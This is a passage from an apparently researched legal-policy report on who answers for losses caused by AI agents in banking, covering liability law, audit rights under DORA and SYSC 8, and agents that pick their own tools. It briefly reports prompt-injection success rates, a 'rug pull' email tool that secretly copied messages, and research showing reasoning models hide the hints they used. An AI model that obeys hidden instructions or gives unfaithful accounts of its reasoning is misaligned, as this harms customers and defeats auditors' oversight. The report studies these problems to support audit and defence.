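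The Act does little to help the bank recover its £8 million. Regulators can fine a model provider that hides a weakness from the companies building on its model, but the Act gives those companies no right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make damages claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025. Direct financial oversight of large suppliers doesn't help companies recover their losses either, because it aims to keep services running.

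The Act may still produce useful evidence. If the provider's own tests had shown that a model obeys instructions hidden in attachments, and the model's documentation omitted this, a claimant would have a much better case that the provider had been careless.

### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to giving injured people a right to compensation from the company that made the model. It expressly treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it took every care. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the provider of a model inside an agent. A contract cannot exclude this liability to the injured person.

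Several of the directive's rules suit AI. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after its sale. A court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Without this presumption, a customer who knows nothing about foundation models would have little chance of proving a defect.

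But the directive doesn't cover the losses that a refunds agent usually causes. Only individuals can claim, which rules out the bank, and they can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes do not count. A customer who doesn't get her money back has suffered a purely financial loss, so she cannot claim either.

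An agent's maker could therefore face a claim if the agent wipes a family's photographs from a home computer, but not if it wrongly withholds £10,000. The distinction makes sense in a law developed to deal with defects such as exploding bottles and faulty brakes, but it leaves out most of what agents do in finance. The directive does not bind the UK, and it is unclear whether the UK's older law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers software supplied online.

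### Negligence

Negligence is a more flexible basis for a claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take that care and so caused her loss. Much legal writing about AI prefers other rules, such as strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, with some qualifications, as the main basis for claims against developers of foundation models. He argues that a flexible rule suits a technology with so many uses, and that negligence takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

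The bank's loss is again purely financial, and courts restrict negligence claims for such losses. In *Simaan General Contracting v Pilkington Glass* (1988), a builder working in Abu Dhabi received glass panels in the wrong shades of green. Its subcontractor had bought the glass from Pilkington, and the builder sued Pilkington directly. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because Pilkington had not accepted direct responsibility to the builder. The builder had to claim against its subcontractor, which could then claim against Pilkington. Under the same reasoning, the bank would have to claim against the vendor, and the caps would apply at each step.

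One of Ramakrishnan's two proposed changes to American negligence law would extend a developer's duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model's behaviour is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. If the refunds agent lied to customers to keep their money, its behaviour would closely resemble fraud. Demanding receipts unnecessarily is closer to ordinary bad service, so the extension would probably not cover it.

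He would also let some claimants put their case to a jury without separate evidence that the developer was careless. The model would have to have behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fallen short of what people could legitimately expect of a safe product. American product liability law already has a similar rule for malfunctions. This would help claimants who cannot find out how a provider trained and tested its model, as nearly all cannot in practice.

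Ramakrishnan recognises that the threat of liability has a serious drawback. It discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find may become evidence against them. Reed and colleagues worry that a deploying firm may monitor its agent less for much the same reason. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is not enough by itself, and that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' work beforehand.

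Such regulation need not replace claims for damages. Anthropic (2026) argued in a policy framework for the United States that complying with a federal regime should not by itself protect a company from liability under state law. This is a notable concession from a model provider, but it helps customers less if they have already agreed to a liability cap.

Courts may soon say more about how careful a developer has to be. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident in July. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. A victory for California would make it easier to argue that developers owe the public more care, but it would not settle whether a bank can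 recover the cost of bad refunds.

### A direct claim against a supplier

Legislation can remove the obstacle of financial loss for particular kinds of harm, and the best-known lawsuit over automated decisions relies on such legislation. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination, but did not sue any of the employers.

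*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that American employment discrimination law applies to an employer and to "any agent" of the employer. "Agent" here has its traditional legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected his claims of intentional discrimination but let him proceed with his claim that the software had a discriminatory effect. She reasoned that, on his account, the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants aged forty and over to join an age discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Wiessner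 (2026) reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* that the case survived another challenge in June 2026. Workday says it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups.

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective age claim against Workday, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to end that claim and to refuse permission for wider claims over race, sex, age and disability that could cover millions of applicants. It describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions", and says that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

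No court has decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent. But the case shows that a supplier can spend years defending a claim from people it has no contract with, and the liability caps in Workday's customer contracts don't limit what those people may seek.

The claim against Workday is a weaker guide to the position of model providers, because Workday sold a product designed for hiring and so is closer to the agent vendor. Chang would separate vendors that take a substantial part in hiring decisions from those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring function. A general foundation model doesn't fit clearly into either group. It may produce most of the assessment, but its provider may not know that anyone is using it to assess job applicants. The claim also depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination statutes, and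 a customer with a late refund has no equivalent statute to rely on.

The dispute over who was scored suggests that all these routes are hard to use when people don't know AI was involved. Wiessner reports that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, yet few people have sued over them, possibly because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI. A bank's customer may not know either, and even if she does, she probably won't know whose model it was.

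### What can a provider foresee?

Model providers can reasonably argue that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose product. The same model may help plan holidays, write software and refund bank customers. Its provider has no reason to know a British bank's refund policy or how much money the bank lets its agent spend. If the provider had to answer for every use, it would be insuring other companies' decisions.

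The price of a model reflects this. Suppose a customer like this bank suffers one £8 million loss every hundred years on average. If the provider had to cover such losses in full, it would need to set aside £80,000 a year, two-thirds of the £120,000 it earns from the bank's agent. It would have to charge much more, and careful customers would pay for the mistakes of careless ones unless the provider could tell them apart.

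Under the usual caps, though, the bank already bears nearly all of that £80,000. Shifting some of it to the provider makes sense for defects that the provider can fix more cheaply than the bank, but little sense for losses that the bank could have avoided by setting a lower payment limit.

The argument from unforeseeable uses is also much weaker when the fault lies in the model itself. A tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document is dangerous in a bank, a hospital or a travel agency, so the provider can foresee the danger without predicting the particular use. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have already made unauthorised actions by agents a foreseeable kind of harm. Their argument concerns organisations that deploy agents, but it applies at least as well to the companies that develop the models and investigate the incidents. Providers also advertise their models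 for use in agents, so they should expect customers to use them that way.

American regulators have not settled who is liable for an AI agent's actions. According to Free Press Journal, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unforeseen.

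A fairer division would follow the cause of the loss. The bank would pay when it gave the agent a bad goal or too much access, the vendor when it combined the model and the tools unsafely, and the model provider when it released a model with a weakness that it knew about or should have found. Many losses will have more than one of these causes, so a court would have to estimate each party's share. It would need evidence to do this, but Clifford Chance warns that customers without explicit contractual rights may be unable to see an agent's logs or get the supplier's help with an investigation. A bank without those rights may therefore be unable to prove that the model was at fault.

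## What can audit rights reveal about an AI agent?

An audit right is a contract term that lets the firm, its auditors or its regulator inspect a supplier's records, systems or premises. Outsourcing rules rely on audit rights because a firm that has handed over work has few other ways to check on it. After a loss, an audit may also produce the evidence the firm needs for a claim. A good audit of the refunds agent can establish what the agent did, but it is less likely to establish why, and its findings may go out of date within weeks.

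### What the clauses must contain

The EU's requirements are the most detailed. Under Article 30 of DORA, published on EUR-Lex, every contract for ICT services must oblige the supplier to cooperate with the firm's regulators and to help with incidents, either free or at a price the parties fix in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include:

- "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator;
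- the right to copy relevant documents on site if they are critical to the supplier's operations;
- precise performance targets, and notice of anything that might materially affect the supplier's ability to provide the service;
- the supplier's cooperation when the firm hires testers to attack its live systems.

These "unrestricted" rights have limits. If an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. A very small firm may let an independent third party appointed by the supplier carry out the inspection. Someone has also asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, how unrestricted access can be compatible with laws on the confidentiality of communications. That question also matters for AI agents, because their records consist largely of other people's messages.

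Under the UK's SYSC 8, a common platform firm that outsources a critical or important function must ensure that it, its auditors, the FCA and other relevant authorities have effective access to data about the work, and to the supplier's premises where oversight requires it. The written agreement must preserve the firm's rights to information and inspection. For other firms, these requirements are guidance.

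For common platform firms, SYSC 8 does not count "the purchase of standardised services", such as price feeds, as critical or important. A model provider could argue that it does not owe these audit rights because it sells the same interface to every customer. The agent vendor would struggle to make that argument if it has adapted the agent to the bank's refund policy.

### Pooled audits and certificates

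Few banks can inspect every supplier themselves, and a cloud host with thousands of financial customers could not receive them all. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which fills in the details of DORA for critical or important functions, therefore lets several customers of one supplier share a pooled audit. It also lets a firm use certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides, but only on certain conditions. Among other things:

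- the document must cover the systems and key controls that the firm has identified;
- the auditor must be competent and must have tested whether the key controls work in practice;
- the firm must check that the document is not obsolete;
- the firm must keep the right to ask for a different scope and to carry out its own audit.

Even then, the firm must not rely on these documents alone over time. When a service is technically complex, DORA also requires the firm to verify that auditors have suitable skills. This requirement may be hard to meet for an AI agent, since an auditor who knows how to test a data centre's backups may never have tested a language model.

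For a cloud host, this mixture of documents and occasional visits works reasonably well. When the FCA consulted on cloud outsourcing, respondents objected that visits to data centres could be impractical and raise security concerns, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. The FCA replied that "business premises" is a broad term that may include head offices. Customers can also get much of the useful evidence remotely. Google Cloud's *FCA - SYSC 8*, which matches Google's services to the FCA's rules, points customers to a service-status dashboard, monitoring tools, and logs of what Google's staff have done with a customer's data.

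An auditor of a call centre can listen to recordings, compare them with the bank's policy and interview the staff. Her findings will probably still hold next month, because a team that understands the refund policy won't suddenly forget it. Similarly, backups that restored properly in March should restore in April unless somebody changes the system.

### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose a customer complains that the refunds agent turned her down because she had no receipt. To find out what happened, an auditor would need evidence from at least three companies:

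| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and payment limits | What the agent was able to do | Bank for its accounts, vendor for the agent's tools |
| Instructions and policy documents | What the agent had to work from | Bank for the goal and refund policy, vendor for its own instructions |
| Exact model version and settings | Which system made the choice | Vendor knows what it requested, model provider knows what ran |
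| Log of each action and tool call | What the agent read, did and sent | Mostly the vendor, with payment records at the bank |
| Test results | Whether anyone had seen the problem before | Provider for the model, vendor for the agent, bank for its own trials |
| Notices of model changes | Whether the agent's behaviour could have shifted | Provider, then the vendor, and the bank only if the vendor passes them on |

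The bank's audit right covers the vendor, but its rights over the vendor's suppliers depend on the vendor's contracts with them. Even if the bank has full access to the records, they may be inadequate.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system settled about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days. Internal auditors, not security testers, found some of its most serious faults. The system logged the agents' tool calls, but nobody could match those calls to the decisions they contributed to. The agents had also been using an outdated policy, so they demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Access reviews showed that the agents' accounts had far wider permissions than their tasks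 required.

This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, so it can't show how common such faults are, but it does show what a usable record needs. The agent software kept logs for finding technical faults, but none of it could produce a record of an individual decision that would satisfy American rules on explaining refusals of credit. To produce one, Guda and colleagues had to use the messages between agents, not the calls to the model, as their main evidence, and be able to reconstruct the whole decision from a single case number.

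With a record like that, the auditor might quickly find the cause of the refusal in the receipts case. If an old refund policy that required receipts was still among the agent's documents, the log would show the agent opening it shortly before the refusal. The bank could then delete the old policy and look for every other customer it had affected. If the agent had read only the current policy and demanded a receipt anyway, the log would rule out the old policy as the cause but wouldn't explain the demand.

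### Why a complete record may not explain the agent

An auditor might run the customer's request through the agent again, but the agent may not do the same thing twice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to an open-weight model 1,000 times. They used the setting that should make a model always pick the most likely next word, and still got 80 different answers. The server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. When two words are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks. In an agent, one different word early on may lead to a different tool call several steps later.

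He and colleagues also fixed the problem and got 1,000 identical answers, though the model ran more slowly. Variation between runs is therefore partly an engineering choice, but a bank can't make that choice for a model that runs on somebody else's computers.

The auditor could instead read the agent's account of its reasoning, which many current models write out before they act. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old by now, and the percentages may be quite different for their successors, but the results support the warning from Reed and colleagues that a model's explanation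 has "no necessary connection with the truth". The auditor may also not get the full account, because some providers show customers only a summary.

Experiments are better evidence of why an agent refuses requests than the agent's own explanations. The auditor could submit the refused request 100 times with a receipt attached and 100 times without. If the agent refused 3 of the requests with a receipt and 60 of those without, the missing receipt would clearly matter, whatever reasons the agent had given. This would give the bank a good idea of what to fix, though it would not prove why the agent refused this particular customer in May.

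The experiment only works on the system that made the decision, and that system may no longer exist. Model providers commonly let business customers choose a dated version of a model that the provider undertakes not to alter. This removes much of the risk, but the equipment and software that run the model can still change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults of this kind made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, one of them sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic took weeks to resolve the faults, partly because its privacy controls limited its engineers' access to users' conversations. An audit in July would have been too early to find these faults, and checking the model's name in August would not have revealed them because the name was still correct.

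Customers also have to trust that the named model is the one being used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that a user cannot check which model produced an answer, and that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper one. The vendor of the refunds agent would have a motive to do this, since it pays for the model out of a fixed fee. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given answer.

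The proofs are still very expensive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If the provider passed this on in proportion, proving every answer would add more than £8 million a year to the vendor's £120,000 model bill. Proving a random 1% of answers would still add £84,000 to £114,000 a year, but it would probably catch a vendor that regularly substituted models. A proof would identify the model that produced an answer but would not explain why the model gave that answer.

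### What model providers disclose

Large cloud companies have had years to adapt their contracts to financial regulation. Google Cloud, for instance, has a financial services contract and refers to it throughout its guide to SYSC 8. A bank can often obtain a foundation model through one of these companies. It may then have good audit rights over the cloud company, but those rights won't necessarily extend to the model's developer if that is a different company.

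*Third Party Risk Management*, published in May 2026 by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other trade groups, reports that American banks frequently lack the bargaining power to get audit rights and information from dominant suppliers, particularly in cloud computing and AI. The paper is based partly on a discussion among banks, technology companies (including Anthropic) and current and former regulators. Banks may be unable to obtain test results or performance data, and they cannot credibly threaten to leave when there are so few alternatives. Even a cooperative supplier may not have the information, because models are opaque and change often.

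These groups have an interest in the conclusion, since they want examiners to stop criticising banks for failing to get information that no supplier will sell them. Their practical suggestions don't depend on that. They propose letting banks report suppliers that refuse reasonable requests, so regulators could spot patterns of refusal. They also propose a standard set of questions for suppliers, because banks send many near-identical requests to the same companies.

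Some of the information an auditor wants is public. Model providers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known weaknesses, and the AI Act separately requires documentation for companies that build on a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, includes a test of hidden instructions like those in the refunds example. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded about a third of the time. A bank could use such figures to decide whether the agent should read attachments. But the figures describe the model under the provider's test conditions, not the vendor's agent operating within the bank's payment limits, and they will be different for newer models.

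AI developers vary greatly in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores them on how much they reveal about their models and business practices. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had since changed the criteria and the list of companies. The index measures only public disclosure, and a large bank may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, though a small one probably won't.

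Outside researchers sometimes get much deeper access than a customer would. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

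METR's assessment differed from a customer's audit because it concerned the pace of Anthropic's research rather than a service that Anthropic sells, and METR had no duty to report to a bank. Still, readers of the assessment, much like a bank with a supplier's certificate, have a competent outsider's conclusion but can't check most of the evidence behind it.

Auditors can still learn more than readers of the developer's published report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version described the acceleration of R&D as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one added that it might plausibly exceed two. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low,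 but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Developers do not always redact heavily. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside their companies might go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, none of the four redacted anything else important to its conclusions. How much a developer will let others publish seems to depend on the subject, and commercially valuable research methods are among the most sensitive.

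An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. State laws of this type mainly address severe safety risks, so a good result might reassure a bank that a provider follows its own safety procedures, but it would be poor evidence about refunds. A bank that wanted to replace its own audit with one of these would have to check the scope, as the EU already requires for certificates.

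### Continuous access and notice of changes

If an annual audit goes out of date quickly, the bank could ask for continuous access to the agent's records. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that validating a generative or agentic system once and reviewing it periodically is not enough, because its behaviour changes. They propose placing monitoring software beside each model, with further checks by the firm, its regulators and independent auditors. They illustrate the design with a case study of market manipulation, but nobody has shown that it works across a real bank. The American trade groups also favour continuous monitoring but admit that the tools are at an early stage.

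Access to logs is of little use unless people or software examine them. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and an employee needs five minutes to review each one, the reviews will take about 830 hours a month. That would occupy between five and six full-time employees, over a quarter of the 20 who might have done the work without an agent. A bank would do better to have software check every case for simple faults, such as a refusal that cites a missing receipt, and have people read a sample of the rest.

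Suppliers can reasonably object to some kinds of access. A vendor's instructions to its agent may be the most valuable thing it owns, and details of its defences would help a fraudster. Competitors could use a model's full reasoning to train their own models. Logs also contain customers' personal data, so every extra copy needs protection. But according to Solicitors Journal, a bank often needs summaries of tests, monitoring results and evidence of human supervision, rather than the model's code or full datasets. An independent auditor could read the confidential parts and report only her findings, as METR did, if the bank trusts her judgment.

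Confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding the log of the bank's own cases, because the bank is answerable for those decisions and already holds most of the personal data. The bank should also make sure somebody keeps the log long enough, since customers may complain months after a refusal. Solicitors Journal recommends requiring suppliers to retain decision logs for a set period even after the contract ends.

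Solicitors Journal recommends a minimum notice period for changes to the model, a separate environment where the bank can test the new version, and a right to postpone the change if the risk is unacceptable. The bank could keep a collection of past refund requests with known correct answers and run each new version on it. The collection has to be large. If a new version doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%, a test of 500 requests would show about ten mistakes instead of five, which could easily be chance. A test of 5,000 requests would show about 100 instead of 50, which is very unlikely to be chance.

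The vendor can reliably promise the bank only as much notice as it gets from the model's developer. In 2025 Anthropic committed to giving customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A vendor that builds on such a model and promises the bank 90 days may have to break its promise, and a right to postpone is useless once the old version is gone. Postponing can also be risky, because the old version may be easier to trick with hidden instructions than the new one.

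The bank can collect some evidence without anyone's permission. If it runs the payments tool itself, it can record every instruction the agent sends and reject any that lacks a case number. This record would not include refusals, because the agent sends no payment instruction when it refuses a customer. To record those, the bank would also have to prevent the agent from closing a case until the agent had filed the customer's request, the policy it consulted and its decision in the bank's own records.

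## Who answers when an agent brings in tools and other agents?

Auditors can only inspect suppliers they know about, so subcontracting rules are meant to ensure that a firm learns of its supplier's suppliers before they start work and can refuse them. These rules work reasonably well for a model provider that the agent vendor names in its contract. But an agent can also bring in tools and other AI systems while it works, so a bank using the agent may have to answer for a company that nobody at the bank or the vendor chose.

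### The rules for subcontractors

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025). It supplements DORA and covers subcontracted technology services that support critical or important functions. The rules follow a contract from beginning to end:

1. Before signing, the firm decides whether the supplier may subcontract the service at all. The supplier must be able to identify every relevant subcontractor and tell the firm about it, and the firm must have the skills to monitor the risks itself.
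2. The contract makes the supplier responsible for what its subcontractors provide. The supplier must also pass certain duties down to them, including security standards, contingency plans and the audit rights that the firm and its regulators have against the supplier.
3. The supplier gives notice of any material change to its subcontracting. It can go ahead only if the firm approves or lets the notice period end without objecting.
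4. The firm may reserve the right to terminate if the supplier ignores an objection, acts before the notice period ends without approval, or subcontracts something the contract doesn't permit.

The firm also keeps a register. It should identify the whole chain of subcontractors but concentrate on those that "effectively underpin" the service, including any whose failure would impair its security or continuity. The firm may rely on the supplier's assessment of a subcontractor, but this doesn't reduce the firm's final responsibility.

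Data protection law requires similar steps, even when the work isn't critical. In the UK's version of the GDPR, *Chapter IV Controller and processor* forbids a processor (here, the vendor) from engaging another processor without the controller's prior written authorisation. The bank, as controller, can authorise a specific company or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the vendor must tell the bank about any planned addition or replacement so that the bank can object.

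The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, treats a request for specific authorisation as refused if the controller doesn't answer in time (*Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)*, 2024). DORA's standards treat silence as consent. A bank that overlooks one email could therefore accept a subcontractor under DORA while refusing the same company under the GDPR.

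The EDPB also expects controllers to have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain readily available, however low the risk. One reason is that customers can ask who has received their data. The controller needn't routinely read every subcontract, but it still makes the final decision on each sub-processor.

A known model provider fits this procedure. The vendor names it, the bank checks it and enters it in the register, and the vendor gives notice before switching to another. The provider may have enough bargaining power to refuse audit rights, but the bank at least learns of the refusal before the agent starts work.

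### An identity check that nobody arranged

Suppose the bank also operates in the EU, and a customer asks the refunds agent to pay her refund into a new account. To check her identity, the agent searches a directory of tools and finds an identity-checking service that neither the bank nor the vendor has used. It accepts the service's terms, pays 20p, and sends the customer's name, address and a photograph of her passport. Four seconds later the service returns "match", and the agent pays the refund.

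Much of the technology that lets agents bring in tools and other agents already exists. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which lets agents discover what other agents can do, and Coinbase's x402 system, which lets agents pay for digital services in stablecoins (cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value). In one of the paper's examples, a compliance agent decides it needs a sanctions check.

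Gong expects such dealings to develop first in decentralised finance, where software can already trade through public blockchains. In conventional finance, a new counterparty has to go through account opening, identity checks and outsourcing review. A bank that applies those procedures to its agent's tools is unlikely to face such dealings, but an agent connected to an open directory can bypass the procedures.

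In the identity-check example, every step of the subcontracting rules comes too late. If the contract requires 30 days' notice, the vendor would have had to announce the service a month before the need for it arose. Nobody negotiated audit rights or security standards. The service isn't in the register, so if the customer asks who has her passport photograph, the bank will have to search the agent's logs. If the check supports a critical function, the bank may have the right to terminate its contract with the vendor, but that is a drastic response to a 20p purchase and won't get the photograph back.

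One call to a service may be too small to count as a material change under DORA. But if the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and uses the same service for 5% of them, the service checks 6,000 customers a year. At some point the refund process depends on the service, although nobody decided that it should. The GDPR has no materiality threshold, so if the service acts as a processor, it needs authorisation before it receives the first photograph.

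### Subcontractor, standard service or component

The legal status of the identity check determines which precautions the bank and the vendor should have taken and whom the bank can pursue afterwards, but it doesn't change the bank's own responsibility.

| Status | Example | What the law requires | Whom the bank can claim against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontractor in law | The service does part of the work that the vendor promised the bank | Authorisation as a sub-processor, and DORA's subcontracting rules if the function is critical | The vendor |
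| Service used on standard terms | The bank's own agent signs up to a service that is open to anyone | A DORA contract if the use is ongoing, and a lawful basis for sharing the data | The service, under terms the bank didn't negotiate |
| Component of the bank's own system | The agent downloads an identity-checking program and runs it on the bank's machines | The bank's ordinary duties for its own technology | Usually nobody |

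A company can be a subcontractor even if it offers only standard terms. If the vendor's agent signs up for the company's service to do the vendor's work, the vendor must still notify the bank, get its authorisation and answer for the duties it should have passed down. The standard terms only make those duties harder to pass down, because the company offers everyone the same contract.

Under data protection law, the service's role also depends on what it does with the photograph. It is a processor if it only checks the passport for the bank, but it becomes a controller in its own right if it keeps the photograph to improve its own product, because it is then deciding how to use the data. The bank has then given a customer's data to another organisation for that organisation's purposes, which is much harder to justify than using a processor.

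The AI Act does little to fill these gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that companies that make tools for agents are often neither model providers nor providers of AI systems under the Act. For these companies, the Act relies mainly on contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their component suppliers. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, but they are little help when an agent finds a tool for itself. The EU has also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

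### When every part works as specified

Suppose the identity service's answer was correct. According to its documentation, "match" means the details on a document belong to a real person, not that the sender is that person. The agent treated the answer as proof that it was dealing with the customer, and the payments tool paid the account it was given. The money went to a fraudster who had a copy of her passport. The service and the payments tool did what their makers had promised, and the vendor had never promised that its agent would correctly interpret an unfamiliar service's answers.

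Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation". They draw on Cobbe, Veale and Singh's *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), which argued that several organisations work together through flows of data to produce the outcomes of algorithmic systems. Each organisation can see only part of the chain, so it may not know who else contributed to a result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already written about this problem of "many hands" in computing in 1996. But when an agent selects its own tools, the chain may be different for every customer.

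This also makes incidents harder to report. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful models must report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to the system or model. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that this link is hard to establish when harm results from several components interacting, and when different companies hold the relevant information.

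Reed and colleagues go further and call it "doctrinally incoherent" to make one member of the chain responsible for the whole. This overstates the problem for regulatory responsibility. Non-delegable duties have made one party answer for other people's work since at least the 1880s, and Reed and colleagues themselves would keep the bank primarily responsible. Their criticism is stronger for recourse, because if nobody broke a contract, the bank bears the whole loss even before any liability cap applies.

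Contracts for complex systems often deal with this by making one company responsible for combining the parts, which in the refunds case would be the vendor. This works when an engineer at the vendor connects the identity service to the payments tool and tests them together. When the agent makes the connection, nobody has tested the combination. It is then fairest to hold responsible the company that let the agent choose tools freely, because that company could have prevented the combination without foreseeing it. That would be the vendor if its product searches open directories by default and the bank can't turn this off, or the bank if the bank turned the feature on.

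### A tool that changed after people trusted it

Sometimes the tool itself is defective. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a free tool for sending email from AI agents had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address. Fifteen earlier versions had worked normally. The company that ran the email service had not written the tool.

Guda and colleagues call this type of attack by its established name, a "rug pull", in which a tool's behaviour changes after people have come to trust it. Subcontracting rules would have been little help. A firm that ran the tool on its own machines was using a software component, so no supplier owed it notice of a change. A careful inspection before the first use would have found nothing wrong. The firm therefore has to approve a particular version of a tool and check each new version before the agent can use it.

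### Closed lists of approved tools

With a closed list, the agent may use only tools that the bank has already checked. This restores the right order, with the investigation, the contract and the register entry all coming before the first call. But it also makes the agent less flexible. If the bank needs two days to check a supplier, it can't do so while a customer waits for an answer, so the agent would have to pass her case to an employee.

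In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested software that sits between an agent and its tools and enforces such a list. Before each call, the software removes any information the bank's rules don't allow the supplier to receive and checks whether the agent has authority for the action. It then considers only suppliers that meet seven conditions, including approval, an active contract, the right version and a permitted data location.

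The checks were fast. With 128 suppliers, a typical call took about 0.3 milliseconds when the supplier was fixed in advance and 1.4 milliseconds when the software ranked the suppliers. Waghmare and Sufi also switched off five safeguards one at a time, including the check on suppliers, and their existing tests detected the change every time. A firm could use similar tests to detect when someone has accidentally disabled its supplier list.

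Waghmare and Sufi's most useful result for a refunds agent concerns lost replies. If a payment service pays a refund but its reply never arrives, an agent that turns to a second service may pay the customer twice. They simulated 150 cases in which a supplier had acted but hadn't returned a usable reply. Always trying the next supplier duplicated the action in all 150. Their software instead stopped and recorded that the outcome was uncertain, which caused no duplicates. It also stopped in 50 cases where the supplier had done nothing and a second attempt would have been safe, because it couldn't tell these cases from the others. When it later retried with the same supplier, it still caused duplicates if that supplier had no protection against repeated requests.

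These tests ran the mechanism with scripted requests, simulated suppliers and no AI model, so they don't show whether a list protects an agent against hidden instructions. A simpler program that followed the same rules did equally well in the fault tests, which suggests that the rules matter more than the product.

The software also does not verify the list's information about each supplier, and an agent with its own login to a supplier can bypass the software. Waghmare and Sufi also found that their check on replacement suppliers would accept a record containing no test cases. A bank could make the same mistake in its paperwork by approving a tool that nobody had examined.

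### Narrower permissions and signed records

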